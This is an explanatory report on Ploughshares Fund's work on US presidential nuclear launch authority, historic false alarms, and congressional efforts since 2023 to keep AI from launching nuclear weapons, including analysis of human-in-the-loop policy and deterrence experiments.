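# Ploughshares Fund and human control of nuclear launch decisions

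## Ploughshares Fund and how a nuclear launch is ordered

Ploughshares Fund is an American foundation that raises money from donors and gives it to people and organizations working to reduce, and eventually eliminate, nuclear weapons. It has offices in San Francisco and Washington, and has called itself Ploughshares since a rebranding in 2024. Some of the research it funds examines how a US president orders a nuclear strike and how few minutes the president may have to decide. Now that armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence, there is also the question of how much of the work leading up to such an order a machine should do, and whether a machine could ever give or carry out the order itself.

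The Fund began in 1981. According to Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026), the sculptor and philanthropist Sally Lilienthal invited the civic leader Lew Butler and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Owen Chamberlain to her San Francisco living room, where Chamberlain argued that nuclear weapons were a far bigger problem than any other. During the Cold War, according to Ploughshares' *Our History*, the Fund brought American and Russian scientists together to discuss subjects that included the accidental launch of missiles. It also backed campaigns on chemical weapons and landmines, and didn't narrow its work to nuclear weapons alone until 2009. In 2023, the year the MacArthur Foundation closed what was then the field's largest grant program, the Fund recast itself as a "field builder". It now spends nearly as much on its own programs, such as fellowships and coalitions,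 as on grants.

When Lilienthal died in 2006, the Federation of American Scientists' *Sally Lilienthal, Founder of Ploughshares Fund, Dies* described the Fund as a fund-raising organization without an endowment, which had to raise the money it gave away each year. The Fund now has a long-term capital pool of $19.4 million, according to *Steadfast in a Fractured World* (2025), its annual report for the year to June 2025. That year it received $3.1 million from donors and $2.0 million from investment gains, spent $7.5 million, and drew on reserves for the difference. Grants totaled $3.1 million, down from $4.4 million the year before. Individual grants ranged from $2,000 to $190,000. Samara Dun, who returned to the Fund as executive director in 2025, likens it to a "smart mutual fund for peace and security" because it divides donors' money between established organizations and riskier newcomers.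 The other two leaders are Emma Belcher, president since 2020, and Gretchen Hund, the board chair.

None of the grant descriptions for that year mentions AI. The annual report mentions it once, in describing Women Transforming Global Security, a network the Fund set up with two partners, whose team named norms on AI and nuclear risk as one area for joint work. The Fund has, however, supported some of the best public research on launch procedure. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), written at the Federation of American Scientists with the Fund's support, gives a detailed recent account of the US system. Knight-Boyle states that the views in it are hers alone, so although the study is good evidence of what research the Fund thought worth paying for, it doesn't show what the Fund itself believes about AI.

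### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of perhaps 250 separate systems in the US network, on the ground, in the air and in space. They all support the decision of the president, who can order nuclear use without anyone else's consent, a power called sole authority.

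Planners designed the system around a surprise missile attack, so the missiles' flight time limits how long there is to order a launch. A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one from a submarine near the US coast about half that.

Infrared sensors on US satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine almost instantly. Ground stations relay the data to NORAD, the air defense command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

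Assessment is slower and less certain. Duty teams at NORAD and Strategic Command report how confident they are that an attack is under way. To guard against error, they rely mainly on dual phenomenology, which compares two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and ground radar. But the radars, at five sites from Greenland to California, would detect a long-range missile only about ten minutes into its flight. The president could hear of the attack before then and, as Knight-Boyle points out, order a launch before the radars had confirmed anything.

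If the warning looks credible, officers convene an emergency conference. Normally they bring in increasingly senior people until someone asks for the president. In a massive surprise attack, the head of Strategic Command or the officer in charge at the Pentagon center would probably bring the president in at once. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), the former missile launch officer Bruce Blair wrote that in exercises and real incidents key advisers had often failed to join in time, and that sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command were on the line. He added that in some high-threat situations the briefing might last 30 seconds.

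The president then decides what to do. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase, the "football", with a book of prepared strike options. Officials simplified the book after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense, and a military aide to Bill Clinton compared the result to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can pick one of these options, ask Strategic Command to build a new one, or wait for the missiles to land. In a crisis, building a new option is feasible only for a small number of weapons.

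Estimates of how long a president would have to decide on a nuclear launch range from under ten minutes, a figure the Congressional Research Service takes from outside analysts, to Blair's six minutes or less and Lewis's "at best 2-3 minutes" in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*. They differ partly because analysts subtract different things. Lewis starts with thirty minutes and subtracts the time needed to establish that the attack is real and to get US land-based missiles out of their silos. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* gives 18 to 28 minutes, but that includes the warning, the briefing and the decision. The shorter figures apply to launch under attack, which means firing before the incoming warheads land. A president willing to rely on submarines at sea, which might well survive a first strike, could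 take much longer.

Once the president has decided, he or she takes seconds to prove his or her identity to the Pentagon center by reading out a code from a card called the "biscuit". This code does not unlock the weapons. The center then turns the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that do unlock them. Knight-Boyle allows one minute for this step, and Blair allows a couple.

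Launch crews check the message against codes in their own safes. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. The missiles launch if two of the five crews turn their keys, so six officers could refuse without stopping the launch. Land-based missiles can launch about two minutes after the order reaches the crews. Submarines need 12 to 15 minutes, and firing their missiles takes four people. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

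### Where AI could enter, and what a launch ban would catch

A ban on autonomous launch, such as the one four members of Congress proposed in 2023, forbids a machine from firing nuclear weapons, or deciding to fire them, without a person. Such a ban would apply to the sequence above roughly as follows.

| Step | Time available or needed | What AI could do | Would the ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
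| Detection | Almost none | Spot launches and track missiles | No |
| Assessment | First minutes; radar data at about 10 | Combine sensor data and rate the odds that an attack is real | No |
| Conference | As little as 30 seconds for the briefing | Summarize events and predict the attacker's next move | No |
| Choice of option | 2 to 10 minutes | Draft, compare or recommend strikes | Only if the AI makes the choice |
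| Authentication | Seconds | Check the president's identity | Only if the AI could approve an order no president gave |
| Transmission | 1 to 2 minutes | Format and send the order | Only if the AI could originate one |
| Crew action | About 2 minutes on land, 12 to 15 at sea | Execute the launch | Yes |

Most of the entries in the third column are possibilities. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command and control systems or formal decision procedures. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, also thought that indirect use, in the intelligence and conventional systems that feed the nuclear ones, was all but certain. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, had said publicly that the command would use AI to speed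 up human decision-making, with a human still in the loop.

The ban is firmest at the bottom of the table, where a machine would take over the final step. Shanahan considers that danger well understood and relatively easy to prohibit. The rows near the top are harder to address because AI may be useful there. For example, a system that recognized a false alarm two minutes sooner would be worth having. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research center that works for the Pentagon, listed improved warning sensors and better tools for presenting information to a president among the ways to relieve time pressure.

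Early errors can affect later decisions. Suppose an image-recognition model in an ordinary surveillance program produces a false report that an adversary's mobile missile launchers have left their bases. An analyst, perhaps with a language model's help, includes the report in a summary. An hour later a satellite detects an ambiguous flash, and the duty team looks for other intelligence that would support or undercut the warning. The team finds the summary, which looks like independent confirmation, becomes more confident in the warning, and someone calls the president. A ban on autonomous launch would not have prevented any of this, because AI did not launch anything.

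Shanahan has a similar worry, but adds that the people at the end of the chain may not know AI was involved. He expects automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, to be worst under the stress and haste of a nuclear crisis. He made the point more strongly a year later in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026), arguing that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up their decisions, more than from any direct authority over the weapons. He offers no measurements to support this judgment, and the workings of these systems are largely secret. But it is consistent with the short time available, because a president with six minutes has hardly any chance to ask where an assessment came from.

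### Human in the loop and meaningful human control

Governments usually respond by promising a human "in the loop", a rule that a person must act before a system can carry out a given step. The phrase comes from debates about conventional weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the US definition to 2012, when the Pentagon applied the term to weapons that need a human operator to select and authorize each target. With a human "on the loop", the system can act by itself and the person can only step in to stop it.

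US policy on nuclear weapons starts from the Biden administration's October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. "Executing" covers the bottom rows of the table. "Informing" covers warning, assessment and briefing, so on paper the US commitment is wider than a ban on autonomous launch. But it is a statement of policy, which a later administration can change. The 2012 definition is also little help in applying it, because it concerns an operator who approves a target. It does not settle whether an officer who glances at an AI-generated confidence score and passes it to a superior counts as a human in the loop.

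The Trump administration restated the promise in May 2026, keeping the word "informing" and adding that the promise holds "in all cases". The Pentagon has since begun to revise its guidance on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that officials who previewed the changes in August talked mostly about limited strikes with smaller weapons.

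Meaningful human control is a more demanding standard than having a human "in the loop." It requires the human to exercise real judgment, though there is no agreed test for this. Pakistan has endorsed meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urged every nuclear state to do the same. Russia opposes writing the term into international agreements on military AI, arguing that international law does not clearly define it. Russia has a point about the vagueness, but the standard covers things that "in the loop" leaves out. A president who hears a 30-second briefing and approves the option an AI system ranked first is in the loop by any definition. Whether that president has meaningful control depends on other factors, such as whether anyone on the call knew how the system reached its ranking and whether there was time to doubt it.

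## The Fund's work on presidential launch power and false alarms

A rule that a human must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons would still let a president order a strike alone, within minutes and on a false warning. The Fund argued against that arrangement well before anyone in Congress proposed a ban on launches by AI. In June 2021 Tom Collina, then its policy director, made the case at length to the Senate Armed Services Committee, testifying for himself and William Perry, a former defense secretary. They told the committee that US policy "is focused on the wrong threat".

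They meant the threat of a surprise Russian attack that would disarm the United States. They had found no compelling evidence that either side would have launched such an attack during the Cold War, and they quoted the head of Strategic Command, who thought one unlikely. But preparing for it has meant keeping missiles ready to fire at once and letting one person order their launch. They thought this made it easier to start a nuclear war by mistake, which they considered the greater danger.

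They asked the United States to end the president's power to start a nuclear war alone, to declare that its nuclear weapons exist only to deter or answer a nuclear attack (a policy called sole purpose), and to take its land-based missiles off alert, with no plans to launch them on warning. Three months later, Ploughshares Fund fellow Doreen Horschig made the same recommendations in the Fund's *The Biden Administration's Nuclear Posture Review* (2021) and drafted language for the administration to use in the review it was then writing. She wanted to rule out preemptive strikes, but her draft allows nuclear use in response to a nuclear "threat or attack".

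### When the president is the problem

Congress never passed a law giving the president sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Knight-Boyle traces that authority to Harry Truman, who had little part in issuing the order to bomb Hiroshima and took control of any further use of atomic bombs in August 1945. The National Security Council put the rule in writing in 1948.

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. In the second kind, there is no incoming attack and no deadline, so the risk lies in the president's judgment. Horschig's list of close calls includes a report that Richard Nixon, while drunk, ordered a nuclear strike on North Korea, and that Henry Kissinger put the order on hold until Nixon sobered up. In 1974 Nixon's defense secretary, James Schlesinger, told officers to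 check with him or Kissinger before acting on a launch order. General Mark Milley gave similar instructions near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle points out that officers had no legal duty to follow either set of instructions.

Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. But a launch crew in a bunker would know nothing about the reasons for an order, so in practice refusal depends on a few senior people at the Pentagon center and Strategic Command. Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked the president what was happening and why they were discussing nuclear weapons at all. He thought it implausible, though theoretically possible, that officers would simply carry out an illegal order. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, worried more about a president who becomes erratic during a war, when far more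 strikes could pass as legal.

Collina connected the president's temperament to cases in which the military wakes the president with a warning of attack. After Trump's election in 2016, he explained a petition to take missiles off alert by saying the concern was "mainly about false alarms. That is when you need cool heads," IBTimes UK reported.

### The false alarm of 3 June 1980

Early on 3 June 1980, a computer at NORAD began sending wrong missile counts to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Its routine messages included the number of missile launches, normally 000, but some of the zeros turned into twos, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The messages showed 2 submarine-launched missiles on their way, then 200.

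Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The president's airborne command post taxied into position. Meanwhile, officers at NORAD could see that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off further action. In the Pacific, another command plane took off after officers had judged the warning false, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

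Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip and bad message design. But Defense Secretary Harold Brown later told Jimmy Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin. The false count had already reappeared on 6 June. According to a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), staff contained the alarm before it reached a conference call, but some crews still started their engines.

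This incident may be the source of a famous story about Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. He took a call at three in the morning reporting that 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming, and was a minute from phoning the president when another call reported that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive, following Robert Gates's memoir, dates this to a different false alarm, on 9 November 1979, when test software simulating an attack got into the live displays. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The White House memo places the June conference call in the early morning, which supports Kimball on the hour, but the faulty messages in June did not report 2,200 missiles.

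On 3 June, people helped mainly by comparing the warning with sensor readings that had not passed through the faulty computer, and they had time to do so. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had less to go on in 1983, when a satellite system reported an American launch. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* recounts that he acted on a gut feeling that something was off and reported a false alarm, despite protocol. He was right, but a procedure that gives every duty officer something to check a warning against is a better safeguard than one officer's instincts.

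After the June alarms, Brown warned Carter that the automated parts of the system might mislead again, but wrote in a memo quoted by Time that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. The political scientist Scott Sagan was much less sure, arguing that officials might have gone further if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been worse. The repairs suggest that officials also saw some need to strengthen the human part of the system. A declassified account from the National Security Archive describes a dedicated voice line between command centers, so that staff could override a false computer warning at once. NORAD also got a separate computer for tests, which it had requested before the 1979 alarm but not received for lack of money.

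### Why launch under attack matters

Checks like these help only if the president waits for them. Blair thought safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when launch under attack became an established part of US war plans. Until then, more had depended on confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

The option exists because land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, where a large Russian strike could destroy them. A president who waits may lose the missiles, but launching them on a false alarm would start a war. To remove this dilemma, Collina and Perry proposed retiring the missiles and canceling their replacement, then projected to cost $264 billion over its lifetime. Submarines at sea would deter an attack.

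Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, wrote that the US had roughly 1,500 warheads on land-based and submarine missiles at the time. If Russia had destroyed all 450 land-based missiles, about 1,050 warheads would have remained on submarine missiles. He found absurd the idea that 1,500 warheads would deter Russia but 1,050 would not.

Weaver has two objections to taking the missiles off alert. Their guidance systems were built to run continuously and fairly often fail to restart after maintenance. In a crisis, both countries might also race to put their missiles back on alert, and whoever finished first would be tempted to strike. Wright proposes to prevent the race by deleting the option of launching on warning from the war plans, so that nobody has a reason to re-alert. This is sound for US plans, but Russia could not easily verify that the United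 States had deleted the option.

Weaver also says that in a crisis the United States would send more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert, which would make losing the silos matter less. Weaver thus concedes a good deal to the Fund, because launch under attack would then be useful mainly against an attack that came without a preceding crisis, which the head of Strategic Command had called unlikely.

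### The Restricting First Use bill

The Fund has supported the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, a bill to limit the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced it in 2016. The Fund endorsed it in January 2017 in *Congress Takes on Trump's Sole Authority to Use Nuclear Weapons*, where Collina complained that Congress had more say over the number of military bands than over the use of nuclear weapons. He backed the bill again, as the Fund's policy director, in *No one person should have unchecked power to end millions of lives* (2021), published by Senator Markey's office. When Markey and Lieu reintroduced the bill in April 2023, the same month they introduced their AI launch bill, Senator Markey's office (2023) listed the Fund among seven endorsers. Their statement on the 2025 version, *Sen. Markey, Rep.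 Lieu Statement on President Trump Assuming Control* (2025), lists no endorsers.

The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) would bar federal spending on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized such a strike. A strike counts as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that there has been a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or certain allies. In the 2019 version, the president alone could make that determination, according to *Sen Markey, Rep. Lieu Reintroduce Bill to Require Congressional Approval* (2019), from Representative Lieu's office.

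The change matters for false alarms because the older wording let a president who believed a mistaken warning declare that an attack had begun and launch. The newer wording requires two other officials to confirm the attack, but it does not define a "nuclear strike", so it is unclear whether missiles still in flight would count. If they do not, launching under attack would be first use, and the president would need authorization from Congress. If they do, the two officials would have to join the call and reach a view within minutes, and Blair's account of missing advisers makes it doubtful that they could.

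The bill has never come close to becoming law. In 2025, Markey also drafted a Senate amendment to add the same restriction to the annual defense authorization act, which sets defense policy.

### The defense of sole authority

Supporters of sole authority first stress the need for speed. If a second person must agree and is dead, unreachable or opposed, the United States might be unable to answer an attack, and an adversary who knew this might be more willing to attack. Supporters also value civilian control. For much of the Cold War, some commanders had advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, which presidents withdrew over several decades. The last formal permission, for NORAD's commander, seems to have ended only in 1992. Supporters therefore see control by a single elected civilian as a hard-won improvement, and argue that giving the defense secretary a veto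 would hand part of the decision to an appointee.

Collina and Perry can accept much of this, because they would not change the president's power to retaliate against a confirmed attack. When the United States would be striking first, it usually has time for consultation, and members of Congress are elected civilians too. The harder objection concerns wars already under way. Knight-Boyle notes that presidents often fight without a declaration of war, and that limiting a commander in chief during a war raises constitutional problems. *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on Nuclear Use Authority* proposed a milder change, in which the president would keep the final decision but presidential guidance would set out how he or she must receive advice. A later president could cancel that guidance.

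The Fund also gave the Federation of American Scientists a grant for research by Matt Korda and Mackenzie Knight (now Knight-Boyle) on alternatives to current launch authority, according to an earlier edition of Ploughshares' *Our Grantees*. Knight-Boyle's 2025 study found serious drawbacks in every major proposal, including the bill the Fund had endorsed. She concluded that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist, and that the only real solution is to eliminate them.

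Knight was also a guest on "Command & Control", a September 2024 episode of the Fund's podcast, with two *New York Times* journalists and the political scientist David Kearn. The episode description in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast NukeTalk* covers the president's exclusive launch authority, the Nuclear Posture Review and election-year media coverage, but does not mention AI.

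### What follows for AI

Collina and Perry's testimony and Horschig's report both warn that cyberattacks make false alarms more likely, but they do not discuss AI either. Applying their argument to AI is an inference, but a fairly direct one. The Biden administration's 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop left sole authority in place, so a president could keep the promise and still do everything the Fund was worried about, including ordering a launch in response to a false alarm.

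The June 1980 alarm is a good reason to keep the promise. A machine with authority to act on the launch count would have responded to 200 missiles that did not exist. But the officers who caught the error could check the sensor data directly. If an AI system merged satellite and radar data into one estimate, and the duty team saw only that estimate, the team would still be in the loop but would have no independent data to check the estimate against. Automation bias would make this worse.

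Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s, shows how little control a human in the loop can have. It could set a nuclear strike in motion if it lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions. A few officers in a deep bunker would then launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to the missiles. The officers still had to act, but they would have been cut off from the leaders who could tell them whether the system was right.

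Keeping the sensor readings separate and visible would help a duty team question an AI system's warning. Taking the missiles off alert would give the president more time to hear the team's assessment.

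## The 2023 bill to bar AI from launching nuclear weapons

Ploughshares Fund does not appear to have commented publicly on the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It endorsed the Restricting First Use bill, which Markey and Lieu reintroduced the same month, but that bill concerns the president's power to strike first, so the endorsement doesn't show whether the Fund supports a ban on AI launches. The sponsors' press release for the AI bill, which Framingham Source reprinted, names no outside supporters.

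Other groups did take a position. On 3 May 2023 the Council for a Livable World, which lobbies for arms control, endorsed the bill "wholeheartedly". Its executive director, the former congressman John Tierney, said the bill would reduce the risk that AI launches a nuclear weapon by mistake. Kai Bird, whose biography of Robert Oppenheimer inspired the 2023 film, also backed the bill, according to The Week's *Biographer who inspired 'Oppenheimer' backs bill banning use of AI*.

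### What the bill would have banned

The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would bar the government from spending federal money on using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, unless the system is under meaningful human control. A separate, nonbinding clause expresses the opinion, or "sense of Congress", that AI should not make any decision to launch.

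The ban's scope depends on two definitions. The bill takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The bill itself defines meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets, and of the "time, location, and manner of use".

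So a person would have to control whether the weapon fires, what it hits, and when and how. But the bill's definition sets no minimum time for the decision and doesn't require the person to understand where a recommendation came from. A president who just approved an AI system's top-ranked option would probably satisfy it. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon narrows the ban further, because it excludes software that only drafts a target list for an officer to approve. Such software doesn't engage targets, so the clause on selecting targets would not apply to it.

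Even a system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter might have been legal under the bill, because its officers still had to take the last step in a launch. The bill also restricts spending on the "use" of an autonomous system for a launch, and it's unclear whether that would have stopped the Pentagon from building or testing one.

The sponsors presented the bill as following through on advice from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in an earlier defense authorization act. In 2021 the Commission recommended that the United States publicly affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" and press Russia and China to promise the same. It also wanted talks with each country about AI's effect on stability in a crisis, according to the Arms Control Association.

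A spending ban is stronger than the public affirmation the Commission asked for, but the bill did nothing about Russia or China. Tierney credited the Commission with recommending a human in the loop "at all stages of the nuclear launch process", but the passage the sponsors quoted covers only who authorizes nuclear use.

### From a spending ban to a statement of policy

LegiScan's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) lists 21 Democratic and five Republican sponsors for the House version, and records no progress after the bill went to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees. Markey introduced the Senate version with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders, but no Republicans.

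The sponsors also tried to attach the ban to bills that were more likely to pass. Markey filed a version as an amendment to the defense authorization act in 2023, Fox News reported. That September, Lieu offered a one-sentence amendment to a defense spending bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (2023) would have barred the use of the bill's money to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It was broader than the original bill because it covered every launch, whatever the technology. But it did not define meaningful human control, and it applied only to the money in that one act.

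In 2024 the House approved a related provision, section 1627 of its defense authorization bill for 2025. Accounts of the section conflict. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group that supported it, describes it as a ban on federal funds for launching nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lack meaningful human control, which is very close to the 2023 bill. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in a June 2024 summary of the committee's version, describes it as a declaration of US policy. Both could be right if the House rewrote the section after it left committee.

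The final act contained section 1638 instead. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text.

| Text | Legal form | What it covers | What humans must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | Ban on spending | Autonomous launch and targeting | Keep "meaningful human control", which the bill defines |
| Section 1627, according to FCNL | Ban on spending | Launch by autonomous systems | Keep "meaningful human control" |
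| Section 1627, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | Statement of policy | Critical nuclear weapons decisions | Stay "in the loop" |
| Section 1638, as enacted | Statement of policy | Weapon functions, checks on orders, execution of the president's decisions | Take "positive human actions" in execution |

If FCNL's account is right, Congress gave up an enforceable ban for a statement that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The loss was smaller if the Center's account is right. Keeping a human in the loop for critical decisions could cover assessing an attack or choosing a response, but Section 1638 calls for human action only in the "execution of decisions by the President". AI could therefore do nearly all the work leading up to a decision without departing from the section. Congress began the section by describing how AI could strengthen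 early warning networks and make planning more efficient.

Section 1638 includes one safeguard missing from the 2023 bill. It is now US policy that AI should not compromise the validation of communications from command authorities, meaning the checks that an order is genuine. This is useful because, even with a human in the loop throughout, a launch crew that received a false order with valid codes might turn its keys in good faith.

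Encode, an AI policy group that led a coalition lobbying for section 1638, called it the first US law on AI in nuclear weapons systems. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says the measure ensures that final authorization stays under human control. The section contains no prohibition or penalty, so that claim is too strong. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) equated the policy with what Biden and Xi had affirmed a month earlier, but they were referring to the decision to use nuclear weapons, while section 1638 concerns what happens after the president has decided.

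### The ban returns in 2026

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a 2027 defense authorization bill that would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). This prohibition is categorical, whereas the 2023 bill would have allowed an autonomous system under meaningful human control. The committee did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made eight days earlier, to ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons.

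Most of the committee's language on military AI came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. Liang attributes the Senate's interest to unease about the Trump administration's changes to military AI policy. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In June, Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. The rewrite would matter if the 2023 bill were revived word for word, because the bill adopts the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as of the day the bill becomes law.

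The House Armed Services Committee took a lighter approach and told the Pentagon to address many of the same issues when it updates the directive. Other House members wanted more. One amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, covered AI that would enable even the "semiautonomous" use of a nuclear weapon. In July Beyer, one of the 2023 sponsors, introduced a bill that would require human judgment in lethal strikes by any autonomous weapon (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

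By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still have to agree on a single text, the stage at which section 1638 replaced section 1627 in 2024.

### Is a law needed?

The 2023 bill repeats existing policy, as its sponsors acknowledged. They wanted to write the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop into law so that a later administration could not simply drop it. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) similarly describes changeable national policies as "inadequate" and calls for legislation and international agreements.

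To support the bill, its sponsors quoted a February 2023 State Department declaration that asked states to keep human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions. Kimball points out that the current version of the declaration no longer contains that language. But the Trump administration repeated the main US promise in May 2026.

That record suggests a ban is not urgent, but it is a weak argument against one. If the policy holds, the ban has almost no downside. A president who wanted to abandon the policy would first have to persuade Congress to change the law. Section 1638 gives much less protection because it does not limit what the Pentagon may spend.

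### Warning and advice

A more serious objection is that a launch ban covers the use of AI that governments are least likely to want, but not the uses they are already pursuing. General Cotton's successor at Strategic Command, Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help interpret large amounts of data. Shanahan expects AI to enter nuclear command systems themselves within the next decade and to play a larger part in supporting decisions.

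Kimball wants a law but accepts this objection. He considers a human in the loop necessary but "clearly insufficient", and worries that a president with little time might receive a menu of responses that an algorithm had devised. A similar concern among advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative led to a study with 32 expert interviews. According to NTI (2025), they feared that AI and other new technologies could make the information a human decision-maker receives less reliable, a problem that a rule about who decides would not fix.

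Kimball also proposes that nuclear-armed states keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority, bar AI from choosing targets either in advance or during a nuclear war, and report regularly to an international group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. Disconnecting the algorithms is the easiest of these limits to defend, because officers could still benefit from faster or more accurate warnings. But people who believed a wrong assessment could still pass it on to the president.

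A ban on all AI in warning systems would go further than the launch ban, but it would also rule out tools that might catch a false alarm. Congress should probably pass the launch ban and regulate warning systems separately, with rules on testing and on what officers must be able to check for themselves. The danger is that it will pass the ban and do nothing about warning systems.

### Could automation strengthen deterrence?

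A few writers object to the ban's premise. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, cited in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), have argued that the United States needs its own "dead hand", another name for Perimeter. They worry that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave less time to respond. An enemy might hope to kill the president or cut communications before anyone could order retaliation. If a machine would retaliate anyway, the enemy would have less reason to try.

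The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz studied whether automation could make a nuclear threat more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer doesn't factor that in unless someone programs it to. Handing it the decision makes it harder for a country to back down, like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

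In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would fire automatically when Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack. British and American intelligence had confirmed that this system was on.

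In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public were randomly assigned to read one of these versions or a third with a vaguer threat. Those who read about the automated system thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed attacking, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read that Putin would decide. They also rated the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher.

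In February 2024 the researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people and removed a line saying that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more credible, but the effect on support for attacking was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, showed both versions to 117 members of Parliament in random order. Their support for attacking was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Yet they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases, and their estimates of the risk of an accident did not differ significantly. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate for the automated threat and hedged against the worst outcome, or may have thought it gave them a better excuse for backing down.

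These results suggest that automation can strengthen a threat, though the evidence is uneven and comes from peacetime surveys. They are weaker support for an American dead hand, because the experiments concerned an invader trying to keep NATO out of Estonia and did not test whether automation would deter a nuclear attack on the United States. The participants also knew that the system was on, whereas a real adversary might suspect a bluff.

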